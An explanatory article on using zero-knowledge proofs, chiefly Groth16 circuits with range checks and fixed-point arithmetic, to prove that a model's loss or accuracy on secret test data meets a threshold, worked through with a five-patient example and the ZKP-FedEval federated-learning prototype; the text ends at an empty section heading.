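# Proving that a model meets a performance threshold without revealing the test data

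## What is claimed, what is hidden, and the tools that make it possible

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while telling them nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s, and researchers now apply it to machine learning, where the statement can be about how well a model performs. Suppose a hospital belongs to a network that shares one diagnostic model, and the company that runs the network wants evidence that the model's loss on the hospital's patients is below 0.6. The hospital has measured a loss of 0.48, but it may not disclose that number or the patients' records. The hospital is the prover, which makes the claim and produces the proof, and the company is the verifier, which checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

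Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, so lower is better. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss on one patient is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A model that gave the right answer a 90% chance incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 10% incurs about 2.3. The hospital computes this for every record in its test set, a collection of cases with known answers that played no part in training, and takes the mean:

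L(W, D) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(W; xᵢ, yᵢ)

W stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), D for the n test records, xᵢ for the data on patient i, yᵢ for that patient's correct diagnosis, and ℓ for the loss on a single patient. Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of cases the model gets right. T is the threshold the score must meet, here 0.6.

A cryptographic proof can show that a model meets a threshold, but it can't make up for a badly chosen one. How demanding a loss of 0.6 is depends on the task. With two possible diagnoses, a model that always gives each a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, so 0.6 is only a little better. With ten, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 2.3, so 0.6 looks respectable.

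The network in this example uses federated learning, in which many organisations train one model while keeping their data local. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back the changed weights, which the server averages, giving more weight to clients with more data. To test the shared model, each client runs it on local test records and reports the loss. Although the records stay with the client, Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025) warn in *ZKP-FedEval* that even a single loss value can help someone infer things about the underlying data. The server chooses the model, so it could send slightly different versions over many rounds and observe how the loss changes. In the paper's protocol, the server publishes the model and a threshold, and a client whose loss is low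 enough returns a proof of that instead of the loss itself.

The hospital may have reasons to misreport the results, and other privacy tools don't fully address that problem. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the options. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to mask individual records, gives no evidence that a computation was done correctly. Secure hardware can attest to the program it ran, but the company then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

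### Commitments

Before the hospital can prove anything about its records, it has to pin down which records it means. It does this with a commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The simplest recipe is to join the data m to a long random string ρ and put the result through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint:

com = Commit(m; ρ) = H(m ‖ ρ)

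*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of the two properties a commitment needs, hiding and binding. Hiding means that the commitment leaks nothing about the message m. If an adversary chooses two messages and receives a commitment to one of them, picked at random, no efficient adversary should be able to tell which it is with more than a negligible advantage over a coin flip. This requires the random string, because without it a company that suspected what a record contained could hash its guess and compare the result with the commitment. Binding means that no efficient party can find two different messages that produce the same commitment.

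Hiding means the company can keep the commitment on file for years without learning anything about the patients. Binding stops the hospital from quietly dropping patients on whom the model did badly. This only helps if the hospital commits before it sees the model, since otherwise it could pick easy patients and then commit to them. A commitment also doesn't prove that the records are real. A hospital could commit to ten thousand invented patients, and every later step would still work. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) leaves the authenticity of the data to outside means, such as trusted data sources or additional proofs.

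The model gets a commitment too. In the hospital's case both sides know the weights, and the commitment only records which version the claim is about. When the model is secret, the commitment can also help detect a switch to a different model. Luck and colleagues imagine an insurer that passes an audit with one model and then decides insurance claims with another. If the audit ties the approval to a commitment, customers can demand proof that each decision came from the committed model.

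### The statement, written out

With commitments in hand, the hospital's claim becomes precise. Both sides see the public inputs: a commitment C_W to the model, a commitment C_D to the test data, and the threshold T. The hospital alone holds the witness, the secret values that make the statement true: the weights W, the records D, and the random strings ρ_W and ρ_D. The hospital claims to know a witness for which all of the following hold:

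- Commit(W; ρ_W) = C_W
- Commit(D; ρ_D) = C_D
- L(W, D) < T

Take away the line about C_W and the hospital could use any model it liked, including a lookup table of its own patients' diagnoses. Take away the line about C_D and it could invent records on the spot. The last line is easy to underestimate. It covers the whole calculation of the loss, which means running the model on all n records, as well as the comparison with T at the end. If the proof covered only the comparison, the hospital could type in 0.1 and pass. (The prototype by Commey and colleagues does stop at the comparison.)

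Outside machine learning, *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) applies the same pattern to photographs, with a proof that a hidden location matches a commitment and lies within a stated distance of a public landmark. Awan and Collomosse illustrate the idea with a person who proves they are over 18 without giving a date of birth.

### What the proof guarantees

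*On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) sets out the properties that such a proof must have. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds. If the loss is 0.48 and the hospital follows the procedure, the company's check passes every time. Soundness means that a prover can't get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. This protects the company against false claims about the records behind C_D, but it doesn't guarantee anything about next year's patients.

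Soundness alone is too weak for the hospital's claim. A commitment may be 32 bytes long, and there are vastly more possible datasets than 32-byte strings, so for practically any C_D, some dataset matches it and gives a low loss. Nobody could ever find that dataset, but the statement "a suitable dataset exists" is true even when the hospital's real loss is 0.9.

Knowledge soundness closes the gap by requiring that the prover actually has a witness. Cryptographers define "has" using a hypothetical procedure, the extractor, which may inspect the inner workings of the prover's program. If the program gets a proof accepted with probability p, the extractor must recover a valid witness from it with probability at least p − κ, where κ is a tiny error term. The extracted records must be the ones the hospital originally committed to, because otherwise someone would have found two datasets with the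 same commitment, which binding rules out.

Zero knowledge protects the hospital because the company learns only that the statement is true, which here means that the loss is below 0.6. The standard argument for this uses another imaginary procedure, the simulator, which receives the public inputs but no patient records and must produce proofs that look just like real ones. If it can, the company could learn just as much from a proof made without the records. The hospital's proof therefore reveals nothing else about them.

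The simulator can write convincing proofs without a witness, but a cheating hospital can't, because the simulator has an advantage that the hospital lacks. In Groth's system, that advantage is a trapdoor, a secret number left over from the system's setup. In interactive proofs, the simulator writes both sides of the transcript, including the questions, while a real prover has to answer questions it couldn't foresee.

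### zk-SNARKs and Groth16

An interactive proof is awkward if the company must be online for every proof, or if a regulator wants to check the same proof a year later. Most systems in this field therefore use a zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a zero-knowledge proof that the prover sends as one short message and the verifier can check quickly. "Argument" means that soundness holds against provers with realistic computing power, and "of knowledge" refers to knowledge soundness.

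Groth's 2016 construction, known as Groth16, is the usual reference point. It starts from a circuit, which is the computation rewritten as additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. Comparing two numbers takes extra work in this setting. Nainwal, Kamble and Awathare (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs*, run Groth16 on a toy case in which the prover knows a secret x for which x³ + x + 5 = 35. The secret is 3, and the circuit breaks the calculation into steps: 3 × 3 = 9, 9 × 3 = 27, and 27 + 3 + 5 = 35. The hospital's circuit has the same form but far more steps, and every intermediate value is part of the witness.

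Checking each step separately would be slow and would expose the values, so Groth16 bundles them. It assigns each multiplication its own point r₁, r₂, and so on, and encodes all the left factors in one polynomial A(X), all the right factors in another, B(X), and all the products in a third, C(X). Every multiplication is correct exactly when A(X)·B(X) − C(X) equals zero at all of those points, which is the same as saying that

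A(X)·B(X) = C(X) + H(X)·t(X), where t(X) = (X − r₁)(X − r₂)…

for some polynomial H(X). One wrong step anywhere and no such H exists. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so it's enough to test the equation at a single random point, provided that the prover doesn't know which point and can't tailor its polynomials to it.

The setup picks the secret point and a few other secret numbers, and publishes them only as elements of an elliptic-curve group, a form in which people can add and scale the hidden numbers but can't read them. The prover combines these elements into a proof of three group elements, blended with fresh randomness so that they reveal nothing. The verifier checks one equation using three pairings, operations that each in effect multiply two hidden numbers. The verifier's work grows with the number of public inputs, not with the number of patients or weights.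 zkSecurity (2026), a firm that audits such systems, gives the size of a proof as 128 bytes and says Groth16 is still among the most widely used proof systems.

Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup, which practitioners call toxic waste, can do what the simulator does and forge proofs. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes the usual precaution, a ceremony in which several participants each contribute randomness and destroy their share. Only one of them has to be honest. In the hospital's network, the company can take part itself, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else to delete their share. The ceremony has a general phase that many circuits can share and a phase specific to one circuit. Because T is a public input, the company can tighten the limit from 0.6 to 0.5 without a new ceremony, but a new model architecture would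 require one. Outsiders used forged proofs to withdraw funds from two live blockchain applications that had skipped the circuit-specific phase, though the mathematics of Groth16 was not at fault in either case.

Some systems reduce the setup or do without it. Awan and Collomosse compared Groth16 with two of these, PLONK and Bulletproofs, on one small statement and the same hardware. Groth16 produced a 256-byte proof (the same three group elements, in a less compact encoding) in 0.29 seconds. PLONK, which needs one setup for all circuits up to a given size, produced a 768-byte proof. Bulletproofs, which needs no setup, produced a 1,056-byte proof, but checking it took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.22 for PLONK. Bulletproofs' checking time also grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, which rules it out for a neural network of any substantial size.

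The other setup-free family, zk-STARKs, relies on hash functions and should withstand quantum computers, but its proofs are much bigger. Nainwal and colleagues measured a proof size of 69 KB, against 0.6 KB for Groth16, and a proving time of 3.8 seconds, against 0.055. Their demonstration programs proved different statements, so the ratios are rough, and the STARK's faster verification may reflect the code more than the method. The size gap is solid, though. In *zk-DEAP* (2026), a protocol for adding up encrypted data, the STARK package was also over nine times the size of the SNARK package. At industrial scale, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set developers a target of 300 KiB or less by the end of 2026 for proofs that Ethereum transactions ran correctly.

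For a hospital, 300 KiB is a small email attachment. Size hurts on a blockchain, where many machines store every proof, and in a hospital the extra proving time probably matters more. The quantum threat is also narrower than it sounds. Groth16's zero knowledge is perfect, meaning that simulated and real proofs have identical distributions, so a future quantum computer could forge new proofs but couldn't squeeze patient data out of old ones. (The commitments would have to hold up as well.)

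### Who sees what

A raw score is a loss or accuracy figure reported without proof. A proved score is an exact figure published with a proof that the prover computed it correctly. A threshold proof shows only that the figure is on the right side of a stated limit, without revealing the figure.

The hospital wants a threshold proof with secret data and a shared model, but other schemes keep different things secret. In the accuracy audits that Luck and colleagues analyse, the model is secret and both sides know the test data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also hides the weights, in this case of a language model, and lets an auditor choose the test sequences after the trainer has committed to the model. The score is a public input, so the auditor sees the proved score and compares it with an agreed band. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), the provider commits to both the model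 and the reference data, and the protocol compares the model's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, with a public threshold. *Directional Sharpness* uses the training data. It distinguishes auditing, where the provider trusts the verifier to see those data, from certification, where neither side trusts the other and the verifier doesn't see them.

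| Arrangement | Who sees the model | Who sees the data | What the verifier learns about performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated client, as in Commey and colleagues | Server and clients | The client | That the loss is below the limit |
| Accuracy audit, as in Luck and colleagues | The provider | Both sides | That the error is within the limit |
| Language-model audit, as in Liang and colleagues | The trainer | Both sides, once the trainer has committed | The exact value |
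| Calibration check, as in *Confidential Guardian* | The provider | The provider | Whether the error exceeds the limit |
| Certification, as in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* | The provider | The provider (training data) | A certificate in place of a test score |
| Vendor's secret model, outsider's secret test data | The vendor | The outsider | Whatever the two agree on |

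The last row is the hardest because a prover must know the whole witness, and here the vendor lacks the data and the outsider lacks the model. Either one of them must show its secret to the other, or they must run the test jointly using secure multi-party computation, a family of techniques that lets parties compute on their combined secrets without revealing them to each other.

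## A threshold circuit worked through on five test examples

Groth16 and similar systems prove statements about additions and multiplications, so the hospital has to rewrite its claim in those terms. Suppose the test set has five patients, there are three possible diagnoses, and the model gives the correct diagnoses probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The losses are 0.105, 0.223, 0.511, 0.357 and 1.609. Their mean is 0.561, so the hospital should be able to prove that the model's mean loss is below 0.6.

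### From the records to a sum

The hospital supplies the weights, the five records and the two random strings as secret values. The company already knows the weights, but treating them as secret lets the same circuit work for a hidden model too. The circuit first recomputes both hashes from these values and checks that they equal the public C_W and C_D. The committed records have to include the correct diagnoses, because otherwise the hospital could relabel the fifth patient with whatever the model predicted. Hashing a whole model inside a circuit takes a lot of computation, and some systems avoid it by using a kind of commitment that the proof system can use directly. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in PANDA, a system for proving that small changes to an input don't change a secret model's prediction.

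The next part of the circuit runs the model. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a grid of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The circuit contains five copies of the whole network's calculation, one per patient, which all use the same set of weights. Each copy outputs probabilities for the three diagnoses. The circuit then selects the probability of the correct diagnosis and takes its negative logarithm.

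Circuits use only whole numbers, so the hospital counts the losses in thousandths: 105, 223, 511, 357 and 1,609. Their sum S is 2,805. The mean of five losses is below 0.6 exactly when their sum is below 5 × 600, so the claim becomes 2,805 < 3,000. Multiplying the limit by 5 avoids dividing the sum by 5, which gives strange results modulo a prime when the answer isn't a whole number. For example, modulo 7,919, a sum of 2,806 divided by 5 would be 2,145, because 5 × 2,145 = 10,725, which is 7,919 + 2,806. The primes in common use have 254 bits, but this much smaller one keeps the figures readable.

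### The comparison

Numbers modulo 7,919 run in a circle, and −1 is the same number as 7,918. "Less than" therefore has no built-in meaning, and the circuit needs another way to express it. The usual trick is to subtract and show that the result is small:

d = 3,000 − 1 − S = 194

If S is below 3,000, then d lies between 0 and 2,999, which fits in 12 binary digits (12 bits can represent anything from 0 to 4,095). The extra −1 makes the inequality strict, since a sum of exactly 3,000 gives −1 and fails. To prove that d fits, the hospital supplies twelve secret bits, b₀ to b₁₁, that satisfy these constraints:

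- bᵢ × (bᵢ − 1) = 0, for each i from 0 to 11
- b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2,048b₁₁ = 3,000 − 1 − S

Modulo a prime, the equation in the first line holds only if each bᵢ is 0 or 1. The second line requires these bits to be the binary digits of d. Here 194 = 128 + 64 + 2, so b₇, b₆ and b₁ are 1 and the rest are 0, but the verifier doesn't see these values.

Now suppose the losses add up to 3,100. The difference is −101, which modulo 7,919 is 7,818. Twelve bits can't add up to more than 4,095, so no choice of bits satisfies the second line, and the hospital has no witness. The comparison works only because the number of bits is limited. Thirteen bits reach 8,191, enough to represent every number modulo 7,919, so the check would exclude nothing. The hospital could write 7,818 as 1111010001010 and pass.

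The same limit applies to the primes used in practice. The standard library of Circom, a widely used language for writing circuits, includes a comparison called LessThan. zkSecurity explains that the library does not allow widths above 252 bits for this comparison. According to RareSkills' programming tutorials, some numbers have two valid binary forms at 254 bits, one for the number itself and one for the number plus the prime.

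Developers can also forget to constrain LessThan's output. The output is a flag, 1 for true and 0 for false, and a separate constraint must require it to be 1. zkSecurity's *Common Circom Pitfalls and How to Dodge Them, Part 2* describes a cryptographic library whose circuit ran ten such comparisons on a public key and never constrained the results. A prover could use an out-of-range key and still produce a valid proof. The fix was one line requiring the ten flags to add up to 10.

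### Why each loss needs its own limit

A correct comparison doesn't help if the sum is wrong. Suppose the true losses are 105, 223, 511, 357 and 1,904, which add up to 3,100. If nothing limits the individual losses, the hospital can enter 7,719 in place of 105. Modulo 7,919 that is −200, so the sum drops to 2,795 and the comparison passes. A loss of this kind can't be negative, because no probability exceeds 1, but the circuit accepts negative values unless a constraint excludes them. Requiring each loss to fit in 11 bits, which covers 0 to 2,047, excludes them.

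The prime also has to be large enough for the biggest sum that those limits allow, and 7,919 is too small. Five 11-bit losses can add up to 10,235. If they add up to 7,000, a poor mean of 1.4, the difference is −4,001, which wraps round to 3,918. That fits in 12 bits, so the comparison would wrongly pass. Ruling this out for five 11-bit losses and a 12-bit comparison requires a prime of at least 11,332. A 254-bit prime is large enough even for millions of patients, provided that every loss has a limit.

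Developers have made this mistake in practice. Trail of Bits' *Circomspect has more passes!* (2023), a security firm's account of its tool for scanning Circom code, works through a payment circuit in which a user with an empty account withdraws a number of tokens one less than the prime. The circuit treats the amount as −1, which is less than the balance of zero, so it allows the withdrawal. A similar gap in an early version of the game Dark Forest let players colonise planets far outside the map. *SoK: What don't we know? Understanding Security Vulnerabilities in SNARKs* (2024), a survey of known flaws, finds that the unusual way of programming circuits often leads developers to leave out constraints. Tests with honest inputs won't reveal a missing constraint, because those inputs satisfy the circuit with or without it.

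Adding every possible check is safe but slow. If a complete circuit already takes a loss from a public table with no entry above 2,047, a separate 11-bit check on that loss is redundant. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example why removing such checks requires care. If x + y = 10 and both numbers must lie between 0 and 10, either limit follows from the other and the equation, so either can be removed, but removing both would allow x = −5, y = 15. The paper's tool deletes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply it. On circuits that two programs generated automatically from trained networks, it removed 25.5% of constraints on average and 48.7% at most, and cut proving time by a third on average.

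### Fixed-point numbers and quantised weights

Counting losses in thousandths is an example of fixed-point arithmetic, which represents a fraction as a whole number of equal units. Real systems usually make the unit a power of two and choose it to suit each step of the computation. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for language models, uses units of 2⁻¹⁵ for values between −1 and 1. It uses larger units of 2⁻¹¹ for the model's raw outputs, which can range from −8 to 8 before the model turns them into probabilities. With a fixed number of bits, a wider range requires larger units.

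Weights often get a more compact encoding, called quantisation. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning*, use the common form

r = s × (q − z)

where r is the real weight, q the stored whole number, s a scale and z a "zero point" that keeps q from going negative. With s = 0.01 and z = 128, a weight of 0.354 becomes q = 163, which reads back as 0.35. The scale is itself a fraction, so it also needs a whole-number form. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), which applied this approach to an image classifier with 8-bit weights, replaces each scale with a ratio of two whole numbers.

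Multiplication makes the units shrink. In thousandths, 0.25 × 0.37 is 250 × 370 = 92,500, but that result is in millionths. To return to thousandths, the circuit has to divide by 1,000 and drop the remainder. The hospital does the division outside the circuit and supplies the quotient 92 and the remainder 500, and the circuit checks that

92,500 = 1,000 × 92 + 500, with the remainder between 0 and 999

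The limit on the remainder is another range check. Without it, the hospital could claim a quotient of 300 and a remainder of −207,500, and the equation would still hold. A single unchecked remainder early in the network would let a prover manipulate every later value, including the losses. PANDA has the same remainder check. As with this check, the prover does the hard calculations throughout the system in ordinary software, and the circuit only verifies the answers.

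### Logarithms, exponentials and rounding

The softmax function turns the model's raw outputs, one per diagnosis, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each output and dividing each result by their sum. Computing the loss then requires a logarithm. The circuit can only add and multiply, so it must use a substitute for the exponentials, division and logarithm.

One option is a public table that lists the loss for every probability from 0.001 to 1.000. A lookup argument is a proof that certain secret values all appear in a public table, and it can show that the pair (200, 1,609) is one of the rows without revealing which one. Systems in the PLONK family support lookups directly, whereas plain Groth16 does not. The other option is a polynomial, which a circuit can evaluate with a few multiplications. For the logarithm there is a well-known series:

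−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Stopping after the cube works well when p is close to 1 and badly when it isn't.

| Probability | Exact loss × 1,000 | Table, nearest whole number | Table, rounded against the hospital | Cubic polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 105.36 | 105 | 106 | 105 |
| 0.8 | 223.14 | 223 | 224 | 223 |
| 0.6 | 510.83 | 511 | 512 | 501 |
| 0.7 | 356.67 | 357 | 358 | 354 |
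| 0.2 | 1,609.44 | 1,609 | 1,612 | 1,291 |
| Sum | 2,805.44 | 2,805 | 2,812 | 2,474 |

With the polynomial, the hospital could "prove" that its mean loss is below 0.5 (2,474 is less than 2,500) when it is actually 0.561, even with no flaw in the cryptography. Every term the series leaves out is positive, so the approximation always underestimates the loss, and it does so most for the patients the model got most wrong. A better-fitted polynomial would reduce the error, but the verifier would still need a guaranteed bound on it.

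Rounding to the nearest whole number causes a milder version of the same problem. Each table entry can be up to half a unit too low, so the sum of five entries can be up to 2.5 too low. The hospital can allow for this error by replacing 3,000 − 1 − S with 2,997 − S in the comparison. A sum that passes is then at most 2,997, so the true sum is at most 2,999.5.

That margin covers the rounding of the losses but not of the probabilities. A stored 200 could stand for anything from 0.1995 to 0.2005, and the logarithm magnifies small errors when the probability is low. An error of 0.0005 shifts the loss by about 0.5 units at a probability of 0.9, by 2.5 at 0.2 and by 50 at 0.01. Allowing 50 units for each of the five patients would lower the limit to 2,750 and reject the hospital's honest total of 2,805. It's better to build the margin into the table by computing each loss from the lowest probability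 that the stored value might stand for, then rounding up. The total is then 2,812, which never understates the loss and still passes against the original limit of 3,000. The exponentials need the same treatment one step earlier, with the correct diagnosis's term rounded down and the sum of the terms rounded up.

The table also needs a rule for probabilities that round to zero, where the loss has no upper limit. Capping the loss would understate the worst errors, so the public statement would have to say that the loss is capped. Leaving the row out is stricter, because a hospital with such a patient couldn't produce a proof. The 11-bit limit also blocks some proofs. It allows losses only up to 2.047, so a hospital couldn't produce a proof if the model gave any patient's correct diagnosis a probability below about 13%. A few more bits would allow these larger losses.

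*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proves calculations in double-precision floating point, the format that ordinary computers use. Its system, ZIP, checks that each non-linear result is correct within a stated relative error. The paper reports circuits up to a thousand times smaller for non-linear functions at full precision.

### Which model passed?

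Even perfect rounding of the losses leaves a larger gap. The circuit runs the quantised model, and the clinic may be running the original one with ordinary decimals. The simplest remedy is to deploy the quantised model itself. Otherwise someone has to bound the difference between the two, which is possible if the raw outputs are close. For outputs z₁, z₂, z₃ and correct diagnosis y, the loss is

ℓ = ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃) − z_y

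If quantisation changes every output by at most δ, each of the two terms changes by at most δ, and the loss by at most 2δ. Lowering T by 2δ is therefore enough to ensure that the result also holds for the original model. In the five-patient example, the table's total of 2,812 corresponds to a mean of 0.5624, so the result holds for the original model for any δ below about 0.018.

The bound on δ has to hold for these patients, and a few spot checks can't guarantee that. Zhong and colleagues measured how much quantisation changes the robustness bounds that PANDA certifies, which differ from loss but are affected in the same way. With 14-bit numbers, the bounds changed by at most 0.3% for the ReLU networks in their main results. They changed by 2.5% for a network with sigmoid functions and 6.3% for one with tanh, both smooth curves that PANDA approximates with tables. For a tiny network with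 8-bit numbers, the change was 12.6%. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only empirical, and point to Azkaban, another 2026 system, which tracks intervals through the whole calculation and so guarantees that quantisation can't produce a false certificate. PANDA is faster than Azkaban and has smaller proofs.

### The same test for accuracy

An accuracy circuit opens the same commitments and runs the same model, but does much less computation afterward. Softmax preserves the order of the outputs, so the circuit can compare the raw outputs directly, without exponentials or logarithms. This example uses probabilities because they are easier to read and give the same answers. Suppose the model gave the fourth patient's correct diagnosis 700 thousandths and the other two 200 and 100. The circuit checks whether the differences 700 − 200 − 1 = 499 and 700 − 100 − 1 = 599 fit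 in 10 bits, and both do. If the fifth patient's correct diagnosis got 200 and the others 500 and 300, the first difference is 200 − 500 − 1 = −301, which is 7,618 modulo 7,919 and doesn't fit in 10 bits.

The hospital gives each patient i a secret flag aᵢ, which is 1 if it claims that the model was right. The constraints for correct diagnosis y and every other diagnosis j are

- aᵢ × (aᵢ − 1) = 0
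- aᵢ × (z_y − z_j − 1) fits in 10 bits

When the flag is 0, the second line holds automatically. When it is 1, the correct diagnosis must score higher than the others. The flags add up to 4. If the company requires at least 4 correct answers out of 5, the circuit checks that 4 − 4 = 0 fits in 3 bits. A requirement of 5 would give −1, which doesn't fit. The line restricting each flag to 0 or 1 is as necessary as it was for the bits, because without it a flag of 42 could count as 42 correct answers.

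These constraints let the hospital set a flag to 0 for a patient the model got right, which is harmless because it only lowers the count. Publishing an exact accuracy also requires constraints that force the flag to 1 whenever the model is right. The proof by Fu and colleagues needs both kinds because it shows how many predictions a committed model got right.

The −1 counts every tie as an error, which is the cautious rule. Without it, the correct diagnosis would only have to match the others, and a useless model that gave every diagnosis the same output would score 100%. Quantisation also makes ties more common, since 0.4012 and 0.4009 both become 401. If the deployed software breaks ties by choosing the first diagnosis on the list, the circuit can do the same by keeping the −1 for diagnoses listed before the correct one and dropping it for those listed after. To cover the unquantised model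 too, the correct diagnosis's output should exceed every other output by more than 2δ, the same allowance as for the loss.

The company learns more from the loss than from the accuracy. If the fifth patient's probability were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the accuracy would still be 4 out of 5, but the mean loss would jump from 0.56 to 1.62. But the loss circuit also has to handle the logarithms, the rounding margins and the awkward cases near zero.

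### Other ways to prove that a number is small

*SoK: Zero-Knowledge Range Proofs* (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024) surveys the alternatives to splitting a number into bits. One uses Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. For 194, the hospital could supply 13, 5, 0 and 0, since 169 + 25 = 194. This proves nothing modulo a prime, because the fraudulent 7,818 is also a sum of squares (88² + 7² + 5²). The method therefore needs commitments that bind the prover to ordinary integers.

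Bulletproofs was designed for range proofs on committed values. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) gives the size of a proof for an n-bit range as 2 log₂(n) + 9 elements, so 16 bits take 17 elements and 64 bits take 21. An introduction to the method by the blockchain company Blockstream, also titled *Bulletproofs*, lists the size of a 64-bit proof as 674 bytes. Proving and checking times still grow in proportion to n.

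Bulletproofs usually works with Pedersen commitments, which have the form g^x × h^r for a value x and a random number r, where g and h are fixed public elements of a group. Multiplying two of these gives a commitment to the sum of their values. If the hospital committed to each of its five losses, the company could combine the commitments itself into one for 3,000 − 1 − S, and a short range proof would show that S is below 3,000. The hospital would still have to prove that the committed losses came from the model. After that, it could prove next month that the same losses meet a new limit of 0.58 with a new 12-bit range proof (16-bit in practice), without running the model again. Each new limit met would narrow the possible values of S.

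With a lookup argument, the hospital would show that 194 appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 4,095. Building a table of 4,096 rows to replace a dozen bit constraints is inefficient for one comparison, but it becomes worthwhile when thousands of values share the table. The conversion program ezkl, one of the two that Xue and colleagues studied, splits large numbers into digits from 0 to 16,383 and looks up each digit, so one lookup replaces 14 bit constraints.

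A wider range of values requires a larger table, which adds to the work of proving. In *TeleSparse*, Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson note that transformers, the networks behind language models, sometimes produce extreme values that the table must cover. They rescale the weights to narrow the range while largely preserving what the network computes, and they remove less important weights. These changes cut proving time and memory by between 46% and 67% and reduce accuracy by about 1%. A prover who makes such changes proves a claim about the altered model, so the commitment must be to that model.

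### Where the cost lies

Almost all of the circuit's constraints come from running the model. The smaller of the two networks that Fu and colleagues tested, which reads handwritten digits, has one layer of 784 × 128 weights and another of 128 × 10, so it needs 101,632 multiplications for each image. If both the weights and the data are secret, a straightforward Groth16 circuit needs one constraint per multiplication. The sign checks for the network's 128 ReLUs, at 16 bits each, add only about 2,200 more.

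When the verifier already knows the weights, as the company does here, a different circuit could include them as constants instead of secret values. Multiplying a secret number by a constant requires no constraint of its own. *Bionetta* (2025) bases its system on this approach. It suits a model that rarely changes, but a federated model would need a new Groth16 ceremony every round.

Other systems keep the weights secret and check whole matrix products at once. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) applies the sum-check protocol to these layers, replacing the check of a large matrix product with a short series of checks on polynomials at random points. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) speeds up the convolutions in image models. Once multiplication takes little computation, the ReLUs, rescaling steps and range checks make up a much larger share of the total, so removing redundant checks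 can save a lot of work.

*Range-Arithmetic* (2025) combines sum-check with range proofs on a digit-reading network of about 10,000 parameters. Proving one prediction took about 230 milliseconds, and checking it took 154. At that rate, proving predictions for 10,000 test images would take about 38 minutes. Larger models require far more work, and Xue and colleagues cite benchmarks in which proving a prediction took at least 10,000 times as much computation as making it.

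The final comparison is a very small part of the computation. For 10,000 patients and a limit of 0.6, the scaled limit is 6,000,000, which fits in 23 bits, so the comparison takes 24 constraints. By contrast, running the digit-reading network of Fu and colleagues on 10,000 images takes about a billion multiplications. The prototype by Commey and colleagues leaves the step of running the model out of its proof.

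## A federated client proves that its loss is below a limit

Commey and colleagues designed ZKP-FedEval for networks like the hospital's. At the start of a round, the server publishes the current model, the loss limit and a nonce, a number it uses only once. A client whose mean loss is below the limit sends back a Groth16 proof, and any other client reports a failure or sends nothing. The server checks each proof against a hash of the model, the limit and the nonce, and counts the valid proofs. If 17 of 20 hospitals pass at a limit of 0.6, the company learns which ones passed, but not whether a particular loss was 0.59 or 0.05.

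The count is a coarse measure because it gives a clinic with 50 patients the same weight as a hospital with 50,000, whereas the network's overall loss would give the hospital more weight. A client can also report a failure without evidence. A hospital with a loss of 0.1 could say it had failed, and the company couldn't tell. To prevent that, a client reporting a failure would have to prove that its loss is not below the limit.

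The experiments used two public datasets: MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and UCI HAR, which contains smartphone sensor readings from people doing six activities. The server trained each model for one pass over 10% of the training data. Between 5 and 20 simulated clients then shared the test data, with loss limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and three random seeds for each configuration. The main results were:

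| Dataset | Clients | Client's time | Time to verify | Data sent per client | Clients with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 0.49 s | 0.32 s | 0.79 KiB | 100% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.44 s | 0.31 s | 0.79 KiB | 100% |
| MNIST | 20 | 0.41 s | 0.31 s | 0.79 KiB | 100% |
| Activity | 5 | 0.13 s | 0.10 s | 0.26 KiB | 33% |
| Activity | 10 | 0.12 s | 0.10 s | 0.26 KiB | 33% |
| Activity | 20 | 0.12 s | 0.10 s | 0.26 KiB | 33% |

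On MNIST, every client passed at every limit. On the activity data, about a third passed at the strictest limit of 0.5, and nearly all passed at 1.0 and 1.5. The pass rate at 0.5 was exactly a third with 5, 10 and 20 clients, most likely because every client passed with one of the three seeds and none passed with the other two. If so, the result reflects how well the server's model happened to train, and we can learn little from it about differences between clients.

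In a further test with up to 50 clients, the server's total checking time grew in proportion to the number of proofs. The test used a loss limit of 10, far above the loss of 2.3 for a model that gives all ten digits the same probability.

### What the prototype proves

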